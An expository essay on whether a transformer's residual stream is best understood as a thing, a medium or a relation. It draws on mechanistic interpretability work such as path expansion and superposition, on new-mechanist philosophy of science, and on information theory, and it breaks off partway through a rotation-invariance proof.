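# The residual stream as a communication channel with limited bandwidth: thing, medium or relation

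## What the residual stream is and why it was called a channel

The residual stream is the vector of numbers that a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, holds at each position of the text it is processing. Every working part of the transformer takes its input from this vector and adds its output back to it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) described the stream as a communication channel whose bandwidth is probably in high demand. This description has since become standard in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into steps that a person can follow. It leaves open whether the stream is an object in its own right, a medium through which other parts act, or a short name for the connections among those parts.

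### How a transformer works

The models discussed here are decoder-only transformers, which take text and predict what comes next. A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 in the models that Elhage and colleagues studied). For each token, the model looks up a vector called an embedding, whose length is the width of the stream, usually written d. This width was 768 in the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 and 16,384 in the largest of DeepMind's Gopher models (*Scaling Language Models*, 2021).

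The embedding is the stream's first value. Each token position has its own stream, so a text of 1,000 tokens has 1,000 streams, each d numbers wide. At the bottom of the model, a stream encodes little beyond the identity of its token. At the top, a fixed matrix called the unembedding converts the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores at the last position are the model's prediction.

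A stack of layers lies between the two, each with an attention part and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) part. The attention part consists of several heads that run in parallel. Each head compares the stream at the current position with the streams at that position and all earlier ones to compute a set of weights that sum to one. It then projects each of those streams, takes the weighted average of the projections, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. Only attention moves information from one position to another. The MLP works on one position at a time and contains thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the d numbers in the stream, applies a nonlinear function to that sum, and uses the result to scale a fixed vector, which it adds to the stream.

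The whole architecture therefore has a simple update rule: new stream = old stream + outputs of the heads + output of the MLP. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, splits it into two steps, because the MLP receives the stream after the heads have added to it:

x′ = x + h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

Here x is the stream at one position as it enters the layer, h₁ to hₙ are the outputs of the layer's n heads at that position, and x″ is what the next layer receives. Applying the rule from the bottom of the model upward shows that the stream at any depth equals the embedding plus everything that heads and MLPs have added so far.

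The equations above leave out normalization. Each time a component takes its input, the transformer normalizes the vector, which mostly means rescaling it to a standard size. Some large models of 2026 also depart from the rule. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes models that carry four parallel lanes at each position and mix them between layers. In Moonshot's Kimi K3, a layer can attend to the separate outputs of earlier layers, while in older models it receives only what *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) calls "one crowded running sum".

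The word "residual" refers to this additive design, in which each layer adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. Elhage and colleagues trace the design to the highway networks and LSTMs of Jürgen Schmidhuber's group and to later residual networks for images. Many researchers had called the vector at every depth an "embedding", but Elhage and colleagues preferred "residual stream", partly because they believed that part of the vector at one position often holds information about other tokens.

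### Reading and writing

In this vocabulary, a component (a head, an MLP layer or a single neuron) reads the stream by multiplying it by its input weights, and writes to the stream by adding its output. Both operations are simple arithmetic and can be shown in a toy model with a stream four numbers wide.

Suppose the text is "red car". The stream at "red" is (3, 0, 0, 0) and the stream at "car" is (0, 2, 0, 0). A head at "car" puts all its attention weight on "red". Its input weights pick out the first number, so it reads 3, and its output weights point along the third coordinate, so it writes (0, 0, 3, 0). The stream at "car" becomes (0, 2, 3, 0). A neuron with input weights (0, 1, 1, 0) then reads 2 + 3 = 5. Its nonlinear function leaves positive numbers unchanged and its output weights are (0, 0, 0, 1), so it writes (0, 0, 0, 5). The stream at "car" is now (0, 2, 3, 5), and its last number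 depends on both words.

The head copied the 3 at "red" without removing it, so any number of later components can read it again. The example is artificial in that each item sits on one coordinate. In a real model, an item usually lies along a direction that isn't aligned with any single coordinate. No coordinate is special, because rotating the whole stream and every weight matrix to match would leave the model's behavior unchanged.

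Real heads are wider than the one in the example, but still much narrower than the stream. A head's input matrix turns the d numbers of the stream into a much shorter vector, often of 64 or 128 numbers, and its output matrix turns that vector back into d numbers. The head's output therefore lies in a subspace of at most 64 or 128 dimensions, however wide the stream is. The projections from which a head computes its attention weights are equally short. Heads are this narrow largely because, by convention, the heads of a layer divide the stream's width among themselves. The small models of Elhage and colleagues typically had 12 heads of 64 dimensions in a stream of 768. The largest Gopher model has 128 heads of 128 dimensions in a stream of 16,384, so each head can write to less than one percent of the available dimensions. Newer designs follow this convention less strictly but still use small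 heads. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* lists 96 heads of 128 dimensions for Kimi K3, in a stream of 7,168. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has unusually large heads, with 512 dimensions in a stream of the same width.

### The argument of 2021

Elhage and colleagues began from the update rule, in which each layer changes the stream only by adding to it. This is unusual even among related designs, since the residual networks common in image recognition apply a nonlinear function to their stream. The transformer's stream, they wrote, "doesn't do any processing itself", and all layers communicate through it, which is why they thought of it as a communication channel. This much follows from the equations. Normalization complicates it slightly, because the scale factor depends on everything in the stream at that moment. A large write by one component therefore changes the size at which later components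 read all the other writes. But only the input to each component is rescaled, not the stream itself.

Because reading and writing are linear, multiplying a component's output weights by a later component's input weights gives what Elhage and colleagues call virtual weights, which act as a direct connection between the two. The stream also has many dimensions, so different pairs of components can use different subspaces. Elhage and colleagues observed that heads can very easily write to subspaces that do not overlap at all. This is true of any two heads but not of all the heads in a model, because twelve heads of 64 dimensions with no overlap already fill a stream of 768 dimensions, and the next layer's heads have to share that space.

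What a component writes to the stream persists unless a later layer actively deletes it. This too follows from addition alone, and it does not guarantee that a later component can recover the original number. If a later component writes (0, 0, 4, 0) to the toy stream at "car", the earlier 3 is still a term in the sum, but a component that reads the third coordinate now gets 7.

Elhage and colleagues took this persistence to suggest that the stream's dimensions are something like memory or bandwidth, where bandwidth means the number of dimensions. To see how many were free, they examined the embedding and unembedding matrices with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. In models with wide streams, both matrices were concentrated in a relatively small fraction of the dimensions, which left most of the width for other layers to use. They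 reported this measurement briefly and without figures.

Elhage and colleagues compared the stream's dimension with the number of neurons that communicate through it. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. In a transformer of 50 layers, the first 25 layers therefore contain 25 × 4 = 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and the last 25 contain as many again. Everything the first half passes to the second has to go through a vector with one hundredth as many entries as either half has neurons. OpenAI's report on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), had already defined d, the stream's dimension, as the number of units in each "bottleneck layer" and set the MLP at four times that. Elhage and colleagues added that the demand accumulates over depth, since the stream may be carrying information between many pairs of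 early and late layers at once. In the largest Gopher model, which has 80 layers, each half has about 2.6 million neurons and the stream has 16,384 dimensions, a ratio of 160 to 1.

The figures are different for current models, many of which divide each MLP into "experts" and run only a few of them for any given token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 385 experts of 3,072 neurons in each of its 61 layers, which gives each layer 165 neurons for each of the 7,168 dimensions it reads. Seven experts run per token, so only three of those 165 neurons are active. Halfway up the model, the ratio of neurons in the layers below to dimensions is about 90 to 1 counting only active neurons and nearly 5,000 to 1 counting all of them. Counting the full width stored across the four lanes cuts both ratios to a quarter. The imbalance of 2021 remains, but its size depends heavily on what is counted.

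The counts are exact, but Elhage and colleagues presented scarce bandwidth only as an expectation ("it seems like we should expect"). The number of neurons is an upper limit on how many separate results might need to travel through the stream. Many neurons may be silent on a given token, and many may write much the same thing, in which case the stream carries far fewer separate results than that limit.

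They also supposed that the neurons were "somehow communicating in superposition". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) defined the term the following year. A feature is a property of the input that a model represents, for instance that a word is plural, and superposition means that a representation holds more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions are almost, but not exactly, at right angles, so they interfere. When one feature is active, others appear to be slightly active too. Suppose two features have the directions (1, 0) and (0.1, 0.995). If only the second is present, with strength 5, a component that reads along the first direction gets 0.5 instead of 0. In one demonstration, Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained a small network to store five features in two dimensions. When all five were usually active, the network kept the two most important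 at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was rarely active, it stored more of them, because rarely active features seldom interfere. A stream that uses superposition can thus carry more features than it has dimensions, so its "bandwidth" could mean the number of either.

The last step of the 2021 argument is the most tentative. Elhage and colleagues wrote that they had "seen hints" that some neurons and heads perform "memory management", clearing dimensions that other layers had filled, and that the demand for bandwidth might be the reason. A component could clear a dimension by reading a number and writing its negative. In the toy stream, a neuron with input weights (0, 0, 1, 0) and output weights (0, 0, −1, 0) would read the 3 at "car", write (0, 0, −3, 0), and leave (0, 2, 0, 5). The input and output weights of such a neuron point in opposite directions, and Elhage and colleagues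 found neurons whose weights very nearly do. They also found heads that attend mostly to their own position and whose combined input and output matrix has large negative eigenvalues, so along some directions the head writes back the reverse of what it reads. They didn't report how many of either they found, and they allowed that these components might delete information only under certain conditions, in which case they would be doing something other than general memory management.

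Elhage and colleagues present deletion as a possible consequence of crowding. But according to the statement of author contributions, Nelson Elhage had already discovered evidence of memory-management neurons, and that evidence informed the channel framing. The neurons therefore cannot count as a successful prediction of the framing. The models analyzed in detail could not settle the matter either, because they have at most two layers and no MLPs, so Elhage and colleagues also drew on experience with larger models.

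### Channel, medium, bus, memory

"Channel" is still the usual word. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, uses "shared communication channel", and *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) argues from the update rule that the stream is the only channel between components across layers and positions. Other writers start from the same equation but use different words. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, calls the stream a "single shared medium" and compares it to a wide radio band in which each component transmits and receives on its own frequencies. Mak and Flanigan (2025), in *Residual Matrix Transformers*, call it a "memory bus" in their abstract and a communication channel a page later. They treat its number of dimensions as its bandwidth, reasoning that this number determines how many features it can store.

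Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* emphasizes storage, describing the stream as a "shared memory" that every layer reads and writes. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) also describes it as shared memory, because layers add to the stream without completely overwriting it, and calls it an "information highway". *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) calls it a "persistent computational workspace" and compares each feature direction to a slider that heads and MLPs move. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* calls it a channel, a highway and a shared memory state within a few sentences.

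Most of these authors probably chose their noun to help the reader, and it would be unfair to treat it as a theory of what exists. But the nouns invite different questions. A memory has contents, so it makes sense to look at what it holds and change an entry. If the stream is a channel or a radio band, one asks where a signal came from and where it went, and the band itself explains little beyond how many signals fit. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for locating and editing facts in models, shows how easy it is to switch between views. It defines the residual stream as the collective of all residual connections, which is a fact about wiring, and then uses the same name for the vector of activations at any point along them, which is a state that changes with every input.

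The residual stream may be a thing, a medium or a relation. If it is a thing, it has its own state and causal powers, and it persists while its contents change. If it is a medium, it is real, like the air between two speakers, and components affect one another through it, but it computes nothing itself. If it is only a relation, "the residual stream" is shorthand for the direct links between earlier and later components, and a full list of those links would describe it completely. Elhage and colleagues, who made the channel picture standard, came close to this third view. Comparing their method with an earlier one that inspects the stream layer by layer, they described their approach as deciding that the stream "isn't actually the fundamental object to study", and they multiplied together the weights on either side of it instead.

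## What would make the stream a thing, a medium or a relation

Elhage and colleagues doubted that the residual stream is the fundamental object to study, but they gave no general rule for deciding which items belong in an explanation. Philosophers of science were looking for such a rule long before transformers. The most developed proposals come from the new mechanists, who hold that scientists explain a phenomenon by describing the mechanism responsible for it. They take most of their examples from biology and write much more about parts than about media, which communication theory, the philosophy of information and the psychology of perception cover better.

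### What counts as a part

Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking about Mechanisms*, defined mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. Entities are things, such as molecules, and activities are what those things do, such as binding. Their first example is a signal between two nerve cells. One cell releases neurotransmitter molecules, which diffuse across the gap and bind to receptors on the second cell, changing its voltage. Organization is the arrangement that lets these steps happen. For example, the cells must be close together for diffusion to work.

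Machamer and colleagues write a mechanism schematically as A → B → C. Each arrow stands for an activity, and an arrow that nobody can explain is a gap in the explanation. A transformer's heads and neurons are easy to place in this scheme because they multiply, compare and add, but the stream is harder to place. When a head in layer 3 affects a neuron in layer 9, the stream might be a separate entity between them, with its own letter, or it might be part of the arrow.

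Kaiser's *The Components and Boundaries of Mechanisms* distinguishes entities, which are wholly present at every moment they exist, from activities, which stretch over time and have stages. A calcium ion in a muscle fiber is an entity, and the fiber's contraction is an activity. By this standard, the stream is an entity only if the vector that leaves layer 10 and the vector that leaves layer 11 are one item in two states. If they are two items in a series, the stream is more like the contraction.

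Kaiser also describes entities as material objects with a place in space. Taken literally, this excludes a transformer's heads and neurons as well as the stream, since a head is a mathematical operation that different chips can carry out. The description therefore doesn't distinguish the stream from the heads and neurons. A looser reading is legitimate because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), many new mechanists now share a minimal definition, and philosophers can make its terms, including "entities", strict or lax to suit their purpose.

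One part of Kaiser's account supports counting the stream as a component. An entity can be a component even if it takes part in an activity passively, as long as another component is active. For example, a calcium pump is passive when a molecule of ATP, the cell's fuel, binds to it. So the stream shouldn't be excluded just because it does no processing.

Stuart Glennan set a stricter condition in 1996, requiring parts to have "a kind of robustness and reality apart from their place within that mechanism", so that one could in principle remove a part and study it elsewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this may be too strong for the short-lived parts of some biochemical mechanisms, and a stream is also short-lived, since it lasts for one pass through the model. Researchers do copy a stream's values from one run into another, which looks a little like removing a part,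 but the copy works only in the same model or a very similar one. The same numbers would be meaningless in a model with unrelated weights, because a direction matters only through the weights that read it.

### Components and background conditions

Not everything a mechanism needs is a component of it. A brain needs oxygen to do long division, but an explanation of how it does long division wouldn't cite oxygen. Machamer and colleagues list temperature, acidity and available energy among the conditions that are crucial to a mechanism without being inputs to it, and note that textbooks usually leave out many such conditions. If every necessary condition counted as a component, mechanisms would have no natural limit. Gillett et al. (2022) discuss a version of this worry, called "cognitive bloat", about minds that extend beyond the skull.

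In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Carl Craver proposes mutual manipulability as the test. A part belongs to a mechanism if changing the part changes the behavior of the whole, and changing the behavior of the whole changes the part. Couch's *Mechanisms and Constitutive Relevance* illustrates this with the pupil. A drug that dilates the pupil should alter how the eye handles brightness, and blocking the light that enters the eye should alter the pupil. Waste products drifting through the inner eye are parts of the eye but not components of this mechanism, because they contribute nothing to how the eye handles light.

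Oxygen nearly passes the test. Thinking stops if the oxygen supply stops, and blood flow to a brain region rises when a task engages that region. *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* (Baumgartner and Casini, 2025) reports that Craver excluded the rise in blood flow on the grounds that a person can still perform the task if an experimenter prevents the rise. That argument doesn't exclude the basic supply, which every task requires. But oxygen's effects are less specific than a neuron's. Too little oxygen disrupts everything at once, and no adjustment of the supply makes a person answer 54 instead of 56, whereas stimulating particular neurons can produce a particular movement.

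Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, later replaced the original criterion with a set of matched experiments that make room for this difference. Their example is a roundworm that backs away when something touches its head. To show that a certain touch neuron is a component of this behavior, an experimenter would establish that:

- the worm fails to reverse normally if the experimenter touches its head while blocking the neuron;
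- the worm reverses if the experimenter stimulates the neuron directly;
- the neuron fires when the experimenter touches the head and the worm reverses.

They add a matching condition, which requires the activity that the experimenter blocks or produces to be of the same kind, and in the same range, as the natural activity. Extreme stimulation can kill the neuron, but stroking the worm's head with a hair never does, so killing the neuron this way is not evidence about how the worm responds to touch. Together, the experiments show that the neuron lies causally between the touch and the reversal, and Craver and colleagues hold that this is what it is to be a component.

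The scheme also applies to a transformer, with the prompt in place of the touch and the prediction in place of the reversal. Researchers can delete a direction from the stream, add a vector to it, or record what it contains. The matching condition matters here because adding a vector ten times longer than any the model produces may change the output for reasons unrelated to normal operation.

Causal betweenness is also easy to show for the stream as a whole. Everything that passes from the prompt to the prediction goes through it, so setting the entire vector to zero at every position ruins the output. That experiment shows that the model needs the stream to function, but only more selective experiments can show whether the stream's contents help explain the output.

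Craver and colleagues offer their criterion as sufficient, not necessary, and both exceptions they discuss have counterparts in a transformer. A bicycle cannot work without its bottom bracket, which holds the spindle that the pedals turn, but nobody can drive the bicycle forward by stimulating the bracket, because it stays put. The width of the stream is similarly fixed, and everything depends on it, while the numbers in the stream change with every input. The other exception is redundancy. A person who loses one kidney can still regulate the concentration of the blood, because the other compensates. Likewise, if two heads write the same information to the stream, removing one may change nothing, although both were contributing.

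Couch objects to the 2007 version of the criterion because manipulability is evidence that a part is relevant but does not explain what relevance is. He proposes that a relevant part is a necessary member of some set of parts that together suffice for the behavior, even if other sets would also suffice. It is not obvious that this excludes oxygen. Baumgartner and Casini object that the matched experiments turn components into ordinary links in a causal chain. They add that the experiments cannot show that something is *not* a component, since a part that fails them might be another case like the bottom bracket. In *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, Franklin-Hall (2016) argues more broadly that the new mechanists' constraints do not separate good explanations from inadequate ones.

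Even if these objections succeed, the experiments remain good evidence that something makes a causal difference, though they cannot show what kind of item it is. Altering the current in a telephone wire changes what the listener hears, whether the wire is a component in its own right or only the medium for the call.

### Philosophers on neural networks

Several philosophers have applied the new mechanism to AI. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability*, urged researchers to search for mechanisms in neural networks by coordinating many kinds of experiment, an approach similar to that of the life sciences. Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, described the work as breaking a network into functionally relevant components, finding out what each does, and combining the findings into one account. His examples of components were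 neurons, layers, circuits and activation patterns.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, agree that interpretability seeks mechanistic explanations in the new mechanists' sense. They name neurons, parameters and attention heads as the obvious structural components, but note that these often don't correspond to meaningful functions. They write that most of the field therefore assumes that the fundamental components are features.

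The residual stream is on neither list. It could be included in Rabiza's as an activation pattern. Williams and colleagues offer a more precise way to include it by distinguishing the vehicle of a representation (the item inside the model that carries a meaning) from its content (what the item represents). A direction in the stream could be the vehicle for "this word is plural". Individual directions would then be components, but the whole stream might still be only the space in which they lie.

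These philosophers disagree about whether such questions have a single answer. Williams and colleagues reject the assumption that each network has one true decomposition, and would judge a decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention in a given line of research. On that view, the stream might count as a thing for an engineer who steers a model by adding vectors to it, and as a relation for a researcher who traces which head feeds which. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue instead that every model has a unique ideal explanation in terms of its learned internal structure. They call an explanation faithful to the extent that the activations it gives for each layer match the model's. In a transformer, the obvious activations to compare are the stream's values between layers, so a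 list of direct links between components would have to reproduce those values to count as faithful, even if it never mentioned the stream.

Kaiser describes a position between these two. Scientists choose which phenomenon to explain, and different choices lead to different mechanisms, but once they have specified the phenomenon, the boundary of its mechanism does not depend on their interests. If this is right, anyone who claims that the stream is a thing, a medium or a relation has to specify which behavior they are explaining, and the claim can then be true or false.

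### Media

Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), which founded information theory, divides a communication system into a source, a transmitter, a channel, a receiver and a destination. The channel is "merely the medium used to transmit the signal from transmitter to receiver", for example a pair of wires or a band of radio frequencies. The transmitter does all the encoding and the receiver does all the decoding. But the channel may add noise, and it has a capacity, which is the highest rate at which it can carry information with as few errors as one likes. A channel that does no encoding or decoding can therefore still explain why a message arrived garbled or late.

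The philosopher Fred Dretske, in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), defined a channel by its role instead of its material. Any signal depends on many conditions besides the one it is about. A voltmeter's pointer moves with the voltage, but its position also depends on the stiffness of a spring and the resistance of the leads. As long as these stay fixed, they give the person reading the meter no new relevant information, and Dretske counts them as part of the channel. If the spring begins to loosen unpredictably, changes in the spring also move the pointer, and the spring is no longer part of the channel.

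Dretske's definition helps identify the source of interference in a transformer. Suppose a neuron reads a direction on which one head has written something useful and another something unrelated. The second head's output varies from text to text in ways the neuron's weights cannot account for, so it is a competing source rather than part of the channel from the first head. The stream has added the two numbers accurately. Whether it carried the first head's message badly depends on whether the second head's output counts as part of the stream.

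In the essay "Thing and Medium" (1926), the psychologist Fritz Heider asked why people see objects by means of light, and hear them by means of air, without mistaking the light or the air for the object. He answered that the parts of a thing depend on one another, so its behavior follows largely from its own makeup. A medium consists of many nearly independent parts, each of which takes on whatever the outside world imposes. For example, a struck bell rings at a pitch that its own shape determines, while the air around it can vibrate at the pitch of any bell because air has so little pattern of its own.

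Heider's criterion depends on whether the parts of the supposed medium constrain one another. Herbert Simon, the economist and cognitive scientist, proposed a similar criterion for the parts of a complex system, which is that interactions within a part are stronger than those between that part and others. Kaiser finds Simon's criterion hard to use in biology, because the strengths of different interactions are difficult to compare and the criterion does not exclude background conditions. It is easier to apply to a transformer, where every operation is explicit arithmetic. Writing to one coordinate of the stream leaves the others unchanged, so in this respect the stream is like Heider's air rather than his bell, whose parts constrain one another.

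### Relations

The new mechanists treat relations as part of a mechanism's organization. The closeness of two nerve cells helps explain why a signal passes from one to the other, but it is not a third object between them. If the stream is only a relation, it is likewise part of the model's organization.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts organization with aggregation. An aggregate property is a simple sum of the properties of the parts, such as the weight of a heap of sand, whereas organization depends on how different parts interact. The value of the stream at any depth is a simple sum, so it cannot be what a relational view calls organization, which would lie instead in the virtual weights and the order of the layers. Calling the stream a relation is therefore a claim about this pattern of connections, and it treats the running total as only a record of what the layers have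 added.

Jon Barwise and Jerry Seligman developed a relational theory of channels in *Information Flow* (1997). They start with a whole made of parts, such as a flashlight with a switch and a bulb. The lit bulb carries the information that the switch is on because both belong to the same flashlight and flashlights behave regularly. Barwise and Seligman define a channel as a set of mappings that tie each part to a common core. The core's members are connections, such as the one between this bulb and this switch on this occasion. The channel contains no material beyond what it connects, but it is more than a list of pairs because regularities in the core can involve many parts at once. A relational view of the stream can therefore include facts about several writers and readers together.

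### Four tests

These accounts yield four tests, each of which asks something that evidence about real models can help to answer.

The persistence test, from Kaiser and Glennan, is whether the stream keeps its own identity while its contents change. The intervention test, from Craver and his critics, is whether specific changes to the stream, within the range the model itself produces, lead to specific changes in behavior. The channel test, from Shannon, Dretske and Heider, is whether the stream passes on what components write to it without adding information of its own. The elimination test, which follows from the relational view, is whether a list of direct links between components can replace the stream without loss.

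| Test | If the stream is a thing | If it is a medium | If it is a relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Yes, and its own makeup partly determines its later states | Yes, but components impose its states from outside | No, nothing remains once the components and their links are gone |
| Intervention | Specific effects, some of them due to the stream's own makeup | Specific effects from changing the signal, general effects from changing the medium | Specific effects, all of which a change to particular links could reproduce |
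| Channel | No, it adds or transforms something | Yes, apart from noise and limits on capacity | Yes, trivially, because nothing is there to add anything |
| Elimination | No | For prediction perhaps, but the list would not explain why links compete | Yes |

No single test distinguishes all three of thing, medium and relation. The channel test separates a thing from the other two, and the persistence test, when its result is clear, separates a relation from the other two. The intervention test mainly rules out a fourth possibility, that the stream is a background condition like oxygen, which everything depends on but which has no specific effect when adjusted.

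The result of the elimination test depends on what counts as a loss. Suppose three writers send messages to three readers through a stream of two numbers. With separate wires, each reader could receive only its own writer's number. The stream can't do this, because two numbers cannot preserve three independent ones, so at least one reader will pick up crosstalk or miss part of its message. A complete list of links would include the crosstalk and be enough to predict everything the readers do. But it would not explain why no choice of weights could have avoided the problem, which is that all the links pass through something two numbers wide. Someone who cares only about prediction will therefore say the list is missing nothing, while someone who wants to know which networks are possible will say it leaves out the medium.

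### Blood and visual cortex

Two cases from biology show how the tests work when the answer is fairly clear. The pancreas releases the hormone insulin into the blood, which carries it to the liver, muscle and fat, where it acts to lower blood sugar. Blood easily passes the persistence test because it remains the same person's blood while hormones come and go. It meets even Glennan's strict condition, since a hospital can store it in a bag and give it to someone else. Blood also passes the intervention test. Injecting a normal dose of insulin lowers blood sugar but does not, say, speed up growth, whereas draining the blood stops all the body's functions.

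The channel test gives a more qualified result. Blood delivers insulin largely as the pancreas released it, only diluted and delayed. But other hormones form in the blood itself. The liver releases an inactive protein, the kidneys release an enzyme called renin, and the two react in the bloodstream in the first of several steps toward a hormone that raises blood pressure. In this case, the blood is a place where processing happens. The elimination test also gives a qualified result. A list such as "pancreas to liver, pancreas to muscle" covers a great deal, but it omits that when a person loses fluid, the concentration of many hormones rises at once.

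Blood is thus a thing that serves as a medium. The two answers are compatible because "thing" describes what an item is, while "medium" describes what it does for a particular phenomenon. The same may be true of the stream. If it passes both the persistence test and the channel test, the results would not contradict each other.

The second case looks more like a transformer. V1 is the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes, and it sends much of its output to a neighboring area, V2. In *Cortical Areas Interact through a Communication Subspace*, Semedo and colleagues (2019) recorded from many neurons in both areas at once in anesthetized macaque monkeys. They showed the same image repeatedly and asked which patterns of activity in V1 predicted the fluctuations in V2's responses. To find out, they fitted a table of weights from V1 neurons to V2 neurons and limited how many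 independent V1 patterns the table could use. A few patterns were enough, fewer than they needed to predict a second group of neurons within V1. These were not the patterns along which V1 varied most. Much of the activity in V1 can therefore change without any visible effect on V2. Semedo and colleagues called the few patterns that predicted V2 activity a communication subspace.

This subspace is a poor candidate for a thing. The neurons of V1 persist, but the subspace is defined by how V2 responds to their activity, so changing the connections into V2 would change the subspace even if V1 stayed the same. Semedo and colleagues recorded neurons without stimulating them, so they did not run the intervention test. The prediction is that pushing V1 activity along the subspace should affect V2, and an equally strong push in another direction should not. The channel test has a trivial answer, because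 a set of directions cannot add anything to a signal. The subspace can also be eliminated without loss of prediction, since it contains nothing beyond the fitted table of weights. The table needs only a few patterns, which is an important discovery about the relation between two groups of neurons.

The small subspaces in which a transformer's heads read and write closely resemble this subspace. The full stream differs from them in one way that matters for the tests, which is that the model carries all d numbers forward from layer to layer whether or not any particular component reads them.

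## What the algebra of the architecture settles

A transformer's equations hold for every text and every setting of its weights, so no experiment is needed to establish what follows from them. They largely support the view that the stream is only a relation, because for part of what a transformer does, one can multiply out the equations so that the stream no longer appears, without losing anything. This is harder to do for the rest of the computation.

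### An exact sum

By the update rule, the stream is the embedding e plus the output o of every earlier component:

stream = e + o₁ + o₂ + … + oₙ

In the toy model, the final stream at "car" is (0, 2, 3, 5), which is exactly the sum of the embedding (0, 2, 0, 0), the head's output (0, 0, 3, 0) and the neuron's output (0, 0, 0, 5). Each head in a layer also contributes an exact, separate share. This is hard to see in standard code, which stacks the heads' results into one long vector and multiplies it by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that cutting this matrix into one block per head and adding up the heads' separate outputs gives the same numbers.

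The unembedding is a matrix too, so if we ignore normalization, the score (or logit) of each possible next token is also a sum, with one term for each component. Researchers call the calculation of these terms direct logit attribution.

The sum shows what each component added, which can differ from what it caused. If the head in the toy model had written nothing, the neuron would have read 2 instead of 5 and written 2 instead of 5. So the head is responsible for part of the neuron's term as well as its own.

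No one can recover the terms from the vector either. A single component could have written all of (0, 2, 3, 5), and every later component would respond in the same way. The decomposition describes how the model arrived at the vector, but later components receive only the total.

### Multiplying the stream out

Suppose a component computes a result r and writes it through an output matrix W_O, and a later component reads through an input matrix W_I. If x is everything else in the stream, the later component reads

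W_I(x + W_O r) = W_I x + (W_I W_O) r

The product W_I W_O gives the virtual weights between the two components. In the toy model, the head writes along (0, 0, 1, 0) and the neuron reads along (0, 1, 1, 0), so the virtual weight is 1 and the head's output of 3 contributes 3 to the neuron's total of 5. Once the virtual weight is known, this calculation no longer needs the stream's four coordinates.

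Elhage and colleagues extended this step to whole models in what they call path expansion. Take a model with attention layers and no MLPs. Each layer copies the stream and adds what its heads write, so we can represent the layer as (1 + H), with 1 for the copy and H for the heads. With E for the embedding and U for the unembedding, a two-layer model is

U(1 + H₂)(1 + H₁)E = UE + UH₁E + UH₂E + UH₂H₁E

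Each term on the right is a set of paths from the input tokens to the prediction. UE is the direct path, which uses only the current token and can represent, for example, the fact that "Obama" often follows "Barack". The next two terms move information between positions once. The last moves it twice. Elhage and colleagues describe each pair of heads in it as a "virtual attention head" with its own attention weights.

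"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" uses the expansion to rewrite one-layer models as tables over the vocabulary. For each head, one table gives the score with which each token attends to every other token, and another gives the effect of an attended token on the score of every possible next token. With a vocabulary of 50,000, each table has about 2.5 billion entries. The tables are unwieldy, but they describe the model without referring to a residual stream.

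This is the best argument for the view that the stream is only a relation. Expanding (a + b)c into ac + bc removes the sum a + b without changing the result. Along linear paths, the stream likewise looks like an intermediate result that saves work, though it saves a great deal. With 12 heads in each layer, a path can go through any one of them or skip the layer. That makes 13 choices per layer, so there are 169 paths through two layers and about 23 trillion through twelve.

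Many of these paths may not matter. Elhage and colleagues measured how much the virtual heads mattered in one two-layer model. They ran the model several times with its attention weights fixed, each time substituting head outputs saved from the previous run, which cuts off all paths longer than a chosen length. The virtual heads had only a small effect on the model's loss (its average prediction error), though the researchers expected them to matter more in larger models.

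The attention weights have to be fixed because they depend nonlinearly on the text. Elhage and colleagues run the model once, record the weights, and hold them constant in a second run, which makes the scores a linear function of the input tokens. The resulting list of links is exact, but only for that text, and the model used the stream to compute the recorded weights.

We can also expand the raw score a head uses to compare two positions, which is the product of a reading from each. If each stream is the sum of two writes, the product has four terms, each with one write from each position. The entries in the list then connect two writers and a head instead of one writer and one reader. But the head next applies softmax, which turns its raw scores into positive weights that sum to one, so each weight depends on all the scores. The MLPs, which contain most of the parameters in a standard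 transformer, are another obstacle because each neuron applies a nonlinear function to what it reads.

### Rotating the stream

The equations also leave the stream's coordinates undetermined. Suppose a component writes along (1, 0) and a later one reads with weights (0.6, 0.8), so the virtual weight between them is 0.6. If we rotate both by 90 degrees, the component writes along (0, 1) and the reader's weights become (−0.8, 0.6). The virtual weight is still 0.6, although every number in the stream is different.

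Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) prove the general result in *SliceGPT*. They consider transformers that use RMSNorm, a form of normalization that divides a vector by its length, up to a constant. They rotate the embedding and every output matrix one way, and build the opposite rotation into every input matrix and the unembedding. The proof follows the vector through the model:

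- The embedding now produces a rotated stream.
- Normalization gives the rotated version of its former result, because rotation does not change a vector's length.
- Each input matrix undoes the rotation, so the heads and neurons receive the same numbers as before.
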